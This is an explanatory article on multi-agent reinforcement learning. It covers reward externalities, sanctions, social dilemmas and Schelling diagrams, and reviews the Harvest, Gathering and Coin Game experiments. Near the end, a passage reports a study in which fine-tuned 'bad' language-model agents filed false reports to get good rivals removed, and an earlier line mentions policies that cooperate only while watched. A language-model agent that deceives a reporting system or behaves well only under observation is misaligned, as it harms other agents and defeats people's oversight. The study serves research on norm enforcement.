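# Sanctions and direct effects on other agents' reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning

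## How one agent's action reaches another agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one world, and one agent's actions can raise or lower another's reward. Researchers use small simulated worlds like this to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate, and how fines, seizures and gifts help or hinder cooperation.

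*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a game called Harvest, in which one agent can reduce another's reward in two ways. Five agents share an orchard laid out on a grid, and each apple is worth 1 point to the agent that eats it. An agent can fire a beam at a neighbour, and a hit takes 50 points off the neighbour on that same step. An agent can also eat the last apple in a corner of the orchard. This takes no points from anyone at the time, but apples grow back only near other apples, so the corner stays bare until the game resets. A neighbour that would have fed there may then collect less reward for hundreds of steps.

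The fine is a direct reward externality, which is a change in one agent's reward caused by another agent's action on the same time step. The bare corner is a delayed effect, because the action changed the state of the world, which then lowered the neighbour's later rewards.

### The Markov game

At each time step, a single learning agent observes the state of the world, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

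With $N$ agents this becomes a Markov game. All the agents choose at once, and their choices together, the joint action $(a_1, \ldots, a_N)$, move the world from state $s$ to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$. Each agent $i$ then receives its own reward,

$$r_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_N).$$

Agent $i$'s reward $r_i$ can depend on every agent's action, not just $a_i$. A designer can therefore make agent 5's action lower agent 3's reward on the same step, but doesn't have to. In Harvest, eating an apple rewards the eater and doesn't change any other agent's reward on that step. A fine, however, requires $r_i$ to depend on another agent's action.

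An agent tries to maximise its discounted return, $r_i^0 + \gamma r_i^1 + \gamma^2 r_i^2 + \ldots$, where the superscripts on $r_i$ count time steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a point that arrives 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today, and one 300 steps away about 0.05. Agent $i$'s value $V_i(s)$ is the return it can expect from state $s$, given all the agents' policies.

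The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to give each one its own learning algorithm and let it treat the others as part of its surroundings. Agents trained this way are independent learners. Those of Leibo and colleagues used Q-learning. Each agent kept an estimate $Q_i(s, a_i)$ of the return it would get by taking its own action $a_i$ in state $s$, and nudged the estimate after experience:

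$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a_i)\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, which consists of the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the agent closes. No other agent's action appears in the formula. When somebody fines an independent learner, all that enters its update is a bad number following its own action. (Its view of the grid may show the beam, but it has no model of who fired or why.)

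Treating the other agents as part of the environment is convenient but not quite sound. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an independent learner faces a true Markov decision process when the other agents hold their policies fixed, but not when they are learning too. The same action in the same state can earn a high reward early in training and a low one later, because the other agents have changed. Du and colleagues count this non-stationarity among the main obstacles in the field, since the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply. Leibo and colleagues accepted it deliberately because they wanted to describe what happens when selfish learners interact, and in real life the others do keep changing.

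### Splitting the effect in two

Suppose agent $j$ switches from action $b$ to action $c$ in state $s$, while every other agent acts as it would have anyway. How much does agent $i$'s expected return change?

Let $a_{-j}$ stand for the actions of everyone except $j$. If $j$ plays $c$, agent $i$ can expect the reward of this step plus the discounted value of wherever the world goes next:

$$r_i(s, c, a_{-j}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, c, a_{-j})\, V_i(s')$$

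The same expression holds for $b$. Subtracting one from the other gives the whole effect of the switch:

$$\Delta_i = \underbrace{r_i(s, c, a_{-j}) - r_i(s, b, a_{-j})}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\gamma \sum_{s'} \left[T(s' \mid s, c, a_{-j}) - T(s' \mid s, b, a_{-j})\right] V_i(s')}_{\text{delayed}}$$

The derivation uses only the definition of the return, so the split exists in every Markov game.

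Suppose agent $i$'s expected future return is 80 while the corner of the orchard still has apples and 30 once it is bare. Suppose also that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that $j$'s alternative in both cases is to stand still.

- Fire the beam: $-50 + 0.99 \times (80 - 80) = -50$
- Eat the last apple: $0 + 0.99 \times (30 - 80) = -49.5$

Agent $i$ loses almost the same amount of reward from either move, but the whole loss is in the direct term for the first move and in the delayed term for the second.

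A version of this formula comes from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which used it for a different problem, giving cooperating agents a bonus for exploring the places where they could affect each other. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adapted it to selfish agents that keep track of help and harm over time and respond in kind. Both teams compare $j$'s action with an average over what $j$ might have done, whereas the derivation above uses a single alternative $b$. Zhou and colleagues print the sum over next states without the transition probability that weights each one, while Wang and colleagues take an expectation, which includes these probabilities.

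Wang and colleagues also write that their measure is zero only when neither the rewards nor the transitions of one agent depend on the other. That claim would be too strong for a single switch of action. If the switch gives the other agent 5 points now but causes a discounted loss of 5 points later, the total is zero even though the agent is affected. This is one reason to examine the two terms separately and not only their total.

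The value $V_i$ is calculated with every agent's policy held fixed, so neither term of the split includes benefits that come from another agent's learning. For example, an agent that fines a greedy neighbour may benefit later if the neighbour learns to be less greedy. Zhou and colleagues explain that ordinary learners are bad at pursuing such benefits because a standard algorithm optimises the return within one episode (one run of the game from reset to reset), while a change in another agent's policy shows up only after one or many learning updates. The $-50$ above therefore measures the harm a fine does and excludes any good it may do later by changing the neighbour's behaviour.

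### Tracing a loss back to its cause

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a reward or a loss. The Q-learning update shows why this problem is very different for the two kinds of effect.

A fine enters the update as $r_i$, so a single fine is enough to lower the estimate for whatever the agent was doing at that moment. The loss of the corner enters only through the estimated value of the next state, which is wrong at first. If the agent's rewards first fall 60 steps after the corner went bare, they lower the estimates for the states just before the fall, and later updates carry the change back one state at a time towards the last apple. Algorithms that add up several rewards before they update, such as the one Hughes and colleagues used, shorten this chain but don't remove it. In Harvest, even an empty cell with three or more apples close by has only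 a 5 percent chance per step of growing a new one, so a period of low rewards may also be due to bad luck or another agent's actions.

When an agent eats the last apple, its update for that step includes a reward of $+1$. The agent also loses reward in the later shortage, but that loss comes late and is discounted. Its neighbours' losses never enter its update, because the update uses only its own rewards. A neighbour can change this by firing a beam that fines the offender, which adds a large negative reward to the offender's update soon after the offence.

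A fine arrives when another agent fires the beam, which may be some time after the offence. If the beam hits ten steps late, while the offender is walking towards another patch, the offender's estimate of the value of walking drops first. Hughes and colleagues found evidence that such timing matters a great deal. They gave their agents a pseudoreward, an internal reward that the designer adds to shape learning and that does not come from the environment. One version penalised an agent for recently earning more than the others. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, groups of five agents with this penalty learned to keep the river clean, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty. In Harvest, a penalty for earning *less* than others led agents to fine over-harvesters, again only if the penalty coincided with the over-harvesting. The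 delayed signals were these internal penalties, not fines, so the experiments support a claim about timing in general more than one about fines.

A toy experiment in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) shows the same problem with pollution instead of apples. A Q-learner moves along a line and chooses among a fast action that pollutes heavily, a slow action that pollutes moderately, and a detour that lowers its reward but reduces existing pollution. Pollution accumulates in the state. With only its own rewards, the learner overwhelmingly chose the fast action, and total welfare was low. When a second party, the principal, paid it a subsidy for each detour, regardless of the pollution level, it increasingly took the detour early in the episode, and pollution fell.

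### When selfish learning hurts everyone

The games in which researchers study fines and gifts are mostly social dilemmas: each agent gains by acting selfishly, and all of them lose if all do. In the smallest kind, two players choose once, each either cooperating or defecting. If both cooperate, each gets $R$. If both defect, each gets $P$. If one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets $T$ (for "temptation") and the cooperator $S$ (for "sucker"). Leibo and colleagues use four conditions for a social dilemma:

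- $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

Greed is the wish to exploit a partner that cooperates, and fear is the wish to avoid cooperating alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma ($R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$, $T=4$) contains both. The Stag Hunt ($R=4$, $P=1$, $S=0$, $T=3$) contains only fear, because a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. Chicken ($R=3$, $P=0$, $S=1$, $T=4$) contains only greed.

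An agent in an orchard can step, turn, eat or fire, and only a long run of such actions amounts to greed or restraint. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies. They choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks other agents, and count policies below one threshold as cooperating and policies above a second, higher threshold as defecting, with those in between in neither set. They then play the trained policies against each other and enter the average returns in a two-by-two table, the empirical payoff matrix. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game, together with its two sets of policies, in which the returns from some state satisfy the four conditions. When the two agents differ in what they can do or earn, one table of four numbers is not enough, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions separately for each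 agent's own payoffs.

With more than two agents the table becomes unwieldy, so Hughes and colleagues replaced it with two curves. Let $C(k)$ be the return to an agent that cooperates when $k$ of the others cooperate, and $D(k)$ the return to one that defects when $k$ of the others cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions: $C(N-1) > D(0)$, so that everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting; $C(N-1) > C(0)$, so that cooperating when everyone else does beats cooperating alone; and $D(k) > C(k)$ either when $k$ is small (fear) or when $k$ is large (greed). Their notation is inconsistent about whether $k$ counts all the cooperators or only the others, but only the second reading fits their examples. They drop the condition about taking turns.

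They also identify a subclass that is relevant to the distinction between direct and delayed effects. A dilemma is *intertemporal* if defecting is the best policy over any sufficiently short stretch of steps. Harvest is intertemporal because the agent that eats fastest earns the most over the next few steps, and the damage comes later.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots $C(k)$ and $D(k)$ against $k$. It shows what an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each number $k$ of other cooperators. The table below gives an invented example for four agents.

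| Other agents that cooperate ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a cooperator, $C(k)$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Return to a defector, $D(k)$ | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Return to a defector that loses 2 to each cooperator | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. We can find the equilibria for the first two rows of returns by checking which row is higher at each $k$. When all four agents cooperate, each sees three other cooperators and earns 7, but would earn 10 by defecting. Once one defects, each remaining cooperator sees two others and earns 5, but would earn 8 by defecting. Defecting earns more at every $k$, so the only equilibrium is for all four to defect. Each then earns 4 and would earn 1 by cooperating alone, although all four would earn 7 if they all cooperated.

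Du and colleagues also use such diagrams to find the minimum viable coalition size, which is the number of agents that must cooperate before each of them earns more than it would if everyone defected. Here the minimum is three, because a cooperator earns 5 when two others also cooperate.

The last row adds fines. Each cooperator now takes 2 points from each defector over the course of the game, and we assume for now that the cooperator loses nothing by doing so. With three other cooperators, an agent now gets 7 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so everyone cooperating has become an equilibrium. Everyone defecting is still one too, because with no cooperators there is nobody to impose a fine, and the first column is unchanged. An agent does better to defect if only one other agent cooperates (4 against 3), and to cooperate if two others do (5 against 4). Learners that start out mostly selfish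 may therefore stay that way even with fines. In practice, each fine also reduces the punisher's own reward, and some agents will cooperate but leave the fining to others, which economists call second-order free-riding.

The table assumes that policies can be sorted into cooperation and defection, an assumption that *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) makes explicit. An equilibrium on the diagram is an equilibrium only between those two kinds of policy. A third kind, such as one that cooperates only while somebody is watching, could beat both and would not appear. The diagram also leaves out the dynamics of the world. Leibo and colleagues studied two grid worlds whose empirical payoff matrices were both Prisoner's Dilemmas, and found a factor that promoted cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other. A Schelling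 diagram is good evidence that a game is a dilemma, but rather weak evidence about what learners will do in it.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the definition to test teams of large language models, in variants of Cleanup and Harvest whose hidden rules change between episodes. Because the payoffs depend on the rules, it defines a separate pair of curves for each set of rules.

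### Sanctions, and the designer's choice

A sanction is an action by which one agent punishes or rewards another in response to its conduct. The fining beam is a sanction with a direct effect on the target's reward, but Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, distinguish sanctions from direct effects. A sanction may change nobody's reward at the time and only make the target's future rewards less likely or later. Many actions also cause another agent reward or loss without being sanctions. In the coin-collecting game that Zhou and colleagues use, an agent that picks up the other's coin gains 1 point and the other loses 2 on the same step. This isn't a sanction, because the agent takes the coin to gain the point and not in response to anything the other agent did.

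It can be hard for an observer to tell whether an action is a sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a driver who honks either to scold or to warn of danger, where the driver in front may feel punished either way. Their formal model avoids this problem because the designer declares certain events to be sanctions, all the agents know which events these are, and a public record lists them. This is practical, but it means that a beam an agent fires at random counts as disapproval. The definition above would not count it, and an observer applying that definition would first have to check whether the beam hits offenders more often than it hits everybody else.

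The line between direct and delayed effects is clearer because it follows from the equations, but it still depends on how the designer writes them. Vinitsky and colleagues and *Fairness over Equality* both let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the present state and the actions. With such a reward function, a designer could subtract a point from every agent's reward for each bare patch in $s'$. Eating the last apple in the corner would then immediately lower every agent's reward, even though apples would grow exactly as before. The direct term would become a difference between expected rewards, averaged over the possible next states. The line also depends on the length of a time step. If one step covered what used to be fifty, some of the delayed losses would fall within the step that caused them.

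Punishment can also lower another agent's reward either directly or indirectly. Hughes and colleagues mention in a footnote that their agents fine each other with a beam, whereas earlier work on a similar orchard used a timeout beam. A timeout is indirect because it removes the agent it hits from the game for a while, and the agent loses only the apples it would have eaten in that time.

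## Gathering: removing a rival from play without a fine

A timeout beam is easiest to study in Gathering, a two-player game that Leibo and colleagues designed for their 2017 experiments. Two agents move around a small grid and collect apples. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple reappears after $N_{\text{apple}}$ time steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line. Two hits remove a player from the game for $N_{\text{tagged}}$ steps. A hit does not directly change either agent's reward.

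In Gathering, two hits remove a player from play, but neither hit subtracts points. All the harm is therefore delayed, and the first hit does none by itself. This makes Gathering a useful baseline for games in which a hit also subtracts points.

### What the agents learned to do

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a small neural network that estimates $Q_i$ from what the agent can see of the grid. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. Agents trained for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired its beam divided by the time both agents were in play. They varied $N_{\text{apple}}$, which controls how scarce apples are, and $N_{\text{tagged}}$, which controls how long a removal lasts.

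Agents fired often when apples were scarce and removals were long, and much less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate did change with further learning, it almost always rose.

Agents fought more when the removal time, which Leibo and colleagues call the "conflict cost", was longer. This is because only the loser is removed, and the winner has the apples to itself until the loser returns. An agent that fires loses only the time it spends aiming instead of collecting.

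The learners' settings also affected how often they fired. Agents with a higher discount factor fired more, which makes sense if the reward for tagging comes later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed. Agents with larger networks also fired more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, report that the effect of network size held at every level of scarcity they tried. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim.

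### How to build an empirical payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues tested whether Gathering is a social dilemma by comparing cooperating and defecting policies. They took the cooperators from training runs with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors from runs with scarce apples and long removals. To fill the two-by-two table, they drew two pairs of policies, each with one cooperator and one defector, and matched a policy from one pair against a policy from the other for one episode. They repeated this until the average in each cell settled.

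They built such a table for every combination of $N_{\text{apple}}$ and $N_{\text{tagged}}$ that they tested. Not every table met the conditions for a social dilemma, but most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival can take all the apples. Fear ($P > S$) arises because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

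*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the method, notes that the entries in such a table are sample averages and carry sampling error, and that the simulation time needed to fill a table grows in proportion to the number of strategy combinations. Two players with two kinds of policy need four cells, and twelve players would need 4,096. A Schelling diagram reduces the twelve-player case to 13 by assuming that only the number of cooperators matters. *SocialJax* (2025), a more recent suite of social dilemmas, averages 30 episodes per environment to draw its Schelling diagrams.

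The result also depends on which policies the researcher calls cooperative, so the same game could produce different tables. Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by the conditions they were trained under. For its version of Harvest, *Fairness over Equality* instead barred cooperators from firing the beam or taking apples from sparse areas. Still, a game can fail the test. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applied it to several environments and rejected one because the group as a whole did best when one player defected.

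### Why firing counts as defection here

In Gathering, apples come back on a timer, however many the players take, so a peaceful collector does no lasting damage that another agent might punish. The beam's main use is to remove a competitor for the apples, whatever that competitor has done. Most of this firing is therefore not a sanction under the definition of a sanction as a response to conduct.

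An agent that fired only after a rival shot at it would be using the same beam to enforce peace. But counting shots can't distinguish that agent from a mildly aggressive one, and Leibo and colleagues don't report that any agents learned such a policy.

### Converting a removal into a fine

How large a fine would hurt as much as a removal? Suppose an agent collects $g$ apples per step on average, and that when it returns from a removal its prospects are the same as if it had never left. A removal of $n$ steps then costs it

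$$g + \gamma g + \gamma^2 g + \ldots + \gamma^{n-1} g = g\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 25$, the fraction is about 22.2. If we assume, for illustration, that the agent collects 0.2 apples per step, removing it is equivalent to a fine of about 4.4 points.

The value function gives the same answer. An agent that collects 0.2 apples per step indefinitely has an expected discounted return of $0.2 / 0.01 = 20$. If it must first wait 25 steps, its return is $0.99^{25} \times 20$, about 15.6, or 4.4 less.

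Measured rates vary a good deal. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had large language models write programs that play a ten-agent version of Gathering, with two hits for a 25-step removal. The groups collected between 0.77 apples per step in total, for a simple Q-learning baseline, and 4.59, for the best programs. That is roughly 0.08 to 0.46 per agent, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the equivalent fine runs from under 2 points to about 10. (These averages include any time that agents spent out of play, so the rates while playing may be somewhat higher.)

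Because of discounting, doubling the length of a removal less than doubles the agent's loss. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) used a 50-step removal in a variant of Harvest, again with no direct penalty. The factor for 50 steps is 39.5, so the illustrative agent would lose 7.9 points. It would lose only 20 points if removed permanently. An agent that collected an apple on every step would lose 22.2 points in a 25-step removal, less than half of the 50-point fine in the Harvest of Hughes and colleagues.

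### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the target's loss but not the shooter's gain. Suppose the shooter spends five steps aiming and so loses about 1 point, at 0.2 apples per step. If apples are scarce, each agent may be collecting 0.2 because only 0.4 grow per step, and the shooter can take the whole supply once the target is gone. If apples are plentiful, each agent may be collecting 0.2 because it can't walk any faster, and the shooter gains nothing from removing the target. The table compares both cases with a fine of the same size, using these invented numbers and ignoring any later change in the target's behaviour.

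| | Target | Shooter | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-step removal, scarce apples | −4.4 | +3.4 | −1.0 |
| 25-step removal, plentiful apples | −4.4 | −1.0 | −5.4 |
| Fine of 4.4 points | −4.4 | −1.0 | −5.4 |

The target loses the same amount in every row, but a selfish agent has a reason to fire only in the first one. This fits the experiment, in which scarcity made agents fire. The equivalent fine is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will use a beam. Plentiful apples would normally raise $g$, and so increase the harm of a removal, but they would also take away the motive to fire.

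The formula also leaves out how hard it is for the target to learn from the loss. A fine gives the target a negative reward, but a removal gives it only a run of zeros, and an agent that collects 0.2 apples per step already gets zero on most steps. The target eventually learns mostly to avoid the beam, which would help very little if the beam were meant to change how the target treats the apples.

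Finally, the assumption that the agent returns to the same prospects is often false. A removal near the end of an episode reduces the target's reward by less, since fewer steps remain. And where the supply of apples depends on how many agents are picking them, a removal changes how many apples are available when the target returns.

### When removals save the orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put a timeout beam into an orchard like the one in Harvest. One hit removes an agent for 25 steps, again with no direct effect on anyone's reward. In the laboratory experiments with people that inspired the game, participants could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues preferred the timeout because it works within the game itself and not just on the scores. (Some later papers, such as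 *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), call this orchard game "Gathering" too, although its apples don't return on a timer.)

The agents were again independent deep Q-learners, and their behaviour went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes they harvested poorly, apples stayed plentiful, and they learned not to use the beam. Then they became so good at harvesting that, at the low point, the orchard was bare by about step 500 and they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random. From around episode 1,500 they began to tag each other, at first when apples were very scarce and later when apples were plentiful too. As tagging spread, the total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

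Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to there being fewer agents in play. Agents that are out of the game can't pick apples, so the rest can harvest freely without exhausting the stock. A comparison without the beam supports this explanation, because its final sustainability was considerably lower. They measured sustainability as the average time at which agents collect their apples, which is later if the supply lasts.

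The agents didn't need to target the greediest harvesters. Removing any agent leaves fewer to harvest the apples, so the beam protected the orchard without working as a sanction. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) also argues that the agents achieved sustainability by excluding competitors rather than by restraint, and tries reputation instead. Wu's agents form opinions of each other and share them, and an agent's reputation affects its own reward. In Harvest, this raised the rewards from the environment and made the agents more peaceful.

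Exclusion also made some agents much richer than others. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam, it took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. The other eleven mostly exhausted the rest of the map and earned less. In another experiment, all twelve could use the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. Inequality was highest where each region had a single entrance, which one agent could guard. The first agent to learn to do this earned more than the others. Its lead faded when the regions were equally productive, but lasted when one region had denser, faster-growing apples. No agent gained such a lead when the regions had more entrances or the map had no walls.

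Agents can keep separate territories without using force. Some of the programs in Gallego's study divided the map among the ten agents and never fired. However, all ten agents ran the same program, and the language model that wrote it had instructions to maximise their average reward. No agent was trying to get ahead of the others, so the result shows that a peaceful division is efficient, but it doesn't show that selfish learners would find one.

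Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for agents that tag and agents that don't. Late in training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. However, the average return was highest when seven agents refrained from tagging. Some tagging helped the group, but self-interest led agents to tag more than was best for the group.

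### Permanent removal by report

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) lets language-model agents report each other for breaking rules, instead of firing a beam as in Gathering. An agent that the system removes earns zero from then on. The agents competed over 15 rounds as social media marketers, as chatbots or as fishing crews on a shared lake. Half of them were "bad" agents, which the researchers had either prompted to be aggressive or fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. When a single report was enough to remove an agent, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot games, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. The motive is the same as in Gathering, since removing a marketer leaves more votes for everyone else. In the fishing game, the same bad agents mostly reported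 real offenders, perhaps because over-fishing hurt them too.

Ye and Steinhardt then tested systems that check reports before acting on them. The most reliable one gave less weight to agents with a record of false reports, and each further false report counted more heavily against the reporter. They scored each system by how much more readily it removed bad agents than good ones; random removal would score 1. Against fine-tuned bad agents, this system scored 2.76 in marketing, 2.39 with chatbots and 4.47 in fishing, compared with 1.33, 1.10 and 3.14 when every report led to removal. It came first or second in 11 of 12 test settings. The study sorts agents only into good and bad, and it doesn't test attacks on the language model that checks the reports. It also doesn't measure how much the threat of removal improves the remaining agents' behavior.

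## The Coin Game: taking a coin that costs another agent two points

Agents in the Coin Game have no weapon, but they can lower each other's scores by picking up coins, whereas attacking a rival in Gathering takes no points from it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) designed the game in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* to test agents that meet an unknown partner and play with it only once.

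Two players, red and blue, move up, down, left or right on a 5×5 board. Whenever the board is empty, a coin of random colour appears in a random place with probability 0.1 per step. A player who moves onto the coin collects it and gets 1 point, whatever its colour. If the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points on the same step. In training, a game lasts 500 steps on average.

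The 2-point loss is a direct reward externality. Taking a coin also has a small delayed effect, because its owner can no longer collect it. But a new coin soon appears, and agents cannot damage the board as they can an orchard.

### The payoff per coin

Here, a restrained player takes only coins of its own colour, and a greedy player takes any coin. If half the coins are red, and each player gets a coin half the time when both want it, the average reward per coin is as follows.

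- **Both restrained.** Every coin goes to its owner, so each player gets a point from half the coins and earns 0.5.
- **Both greedy.** Each player collects half the coins and gains 0.5. But a quarter of all coins have its colour and go to the other player, which costs it $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. Each earns 0.
- **One of each.** The greedy player collects all the coins of its own colour and half of the other's, and earns 0.75. The restrained player collects the remaining quarter and loses 2 points on another quarter, so it earns $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$.

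In the notation of the four social dilemma conditions, $R = 0.5$, $P = 0$, $S = -0.25$ and $T = 0.75$. These payoffs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear.

The table uses a penalty of $x$ points in place of the 2-point loss. Each entry is the average reward per coin of the player in that row.

| | Other player restrained | Other player greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | $0.5$ | $0.25 - 0.25x$ |
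| Greedy | $0.75$ | $0.5 - 0.25x$ |

Being greedy earns 0.25 more than being restrained in both columns, whatever the value of $x$, because a player's own choice doesn't affect the penalties it receives. Two greedy players each earn $0.5 - 0.25x$, which is less than the 0.5 that two restrained players each earn only if $x$ is above 0. At $x = 0$, every coin is worth one point to whoever takes it, and the players only compete over who gets it. The direct externality therefore creates the dilemma by itself, whereas in Harvest the slow regrowth of apples creates it.

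Counting reward per coin leaves out the number of coins collected per game, which is higher when both players are greedy because whichever is nearer can fetch each coin. If greedy players collected 10 percent more coins, for example, mutual greed would be worse than mutual restraint only if $x$ exceeded about 0.18.

The matrix fits the behaviour of trained agents fairly well. When Lerer and Peysakhovich played their trained policies against each other, two restrained agents earned 68 points each and two greedy agents 2 each. In a mixed pair, the greedy agent earned 109 and the restrained one −56. The two restrained agents' total of 136 points implies about 136 coins per game. With that many coins, the matrix predicts 102 points for the greedy agent and −34 for the restrained one in the mixed pair. The actual scores fit almost exactly if the greedy agent won about 61 percent of the contested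 coins instead of half. That seems plausible because only the greedy agent had trained against a competitor.

### Why selfish learners take everything

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of selfish agents for 40,000 games per pair, and the agents converged on collecting coins of every colour. Agents that received the sum of both players' rewards learned to collect only coins of their own colour.

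When blue takes a red coin in the Coin Game, red immediately loses two points. This loss doesn't restrain a selfish blue learner, because the $-2$ enters only red's update.

Red could still deter blue by retaliating. Suppose blue is standing next to a red coin. Taking it gains blue 1 point, but suppose that both players are then greedy for the rest of a very long game. Blue loses $x/4$ on every later coin, compared with mutual restraint. If each coin counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before it, blue does better to leave the coin when

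$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \cdot \frac{x}{4} \geq 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \geq \frac{4}{4+x}.$$

For $x = 2$, retaliation can sustain restraint only if $\delta$ is at least 2/3. The agents had a discount factor of 0.98 per step, and roughly 13 steps pass between coins (about ten of waiting and three of walking), which gives a $\delta$ of about 0.77. Retaliation could therefore work, but only by a small margin. With a penalty below about 1.2, the players still face a dilemma, but even permanent retaliation would be too weak to solve it at this discount factor. A larger penalty makes taking the other agent's coin more harmful but also easier to deter.

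Selfish learners don't find this solution. One reason is that the board doesn't show who took which coin earlier, so an agent that sees only the current board can't reward past restraint. But giving agents memory isn't enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained selfish learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent could see what both had done in the previous round. Cooperation emerged reliably only when they removed the dilemma by changing the payoffs so that cooperating was always better.

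### Tit-for-tat built from two trained policies

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The Coin Game has no single "defect" move, so Lerer and Peysakhovich built an approximate version called amTFT. Before play, it learns a cooperative policy by training on the sum of both players' rewards, and a greedy policy by training on its own reward. During play, it switches between the two.

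1. It starts with the cooperative policy and watches its partner's actions.
2. If the partner does something that the cooperative policy would not have done, the agent simulates the game many times from that point. Half the simulations begin with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both halves continue cooperatively. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's gain from deviating.
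3. The agent adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it plays the greedy policy for $k$ steps, choosing $k$ so that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. It then returns to the cooperative policy.

If the partner steals a coin, it gains about 1 point. When both agents take any coin they can, the partner earns 0.5 points less per coin than when both take only their own, so a punishment that lasts for more than two coins is enough to cancel the gain. The length of the punishment depends on the partner's gain from the theft, not on the 2 points the victim lost.

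The greedy phase is a sanction because it responds to what the partner did. The agent carries it out by taking coins, and earns 1 point for each coin it steals. If the partner is greedy too, the punisher gives up the reward from mutual restraint.

The tournament gave these average rewards for the agent in each row, over 1,000 games per pair. (The paper prints them above the caption for a different game, but they agree with its summary for this one.)

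| | Against restrained | Against greedy | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Greedy | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

An agent paired with amTFT earns 65 if it is restrained and only 32 if it is greedy, so greed is no longer the better strategy. Two amTFT agents earn 63 each, close to the 68 of full restraint. Using amTFT still carries some risk, because it tries cooperating again after each punishment. Against a greedy partner it earns −14, whereas a greedy agent would earn 2.

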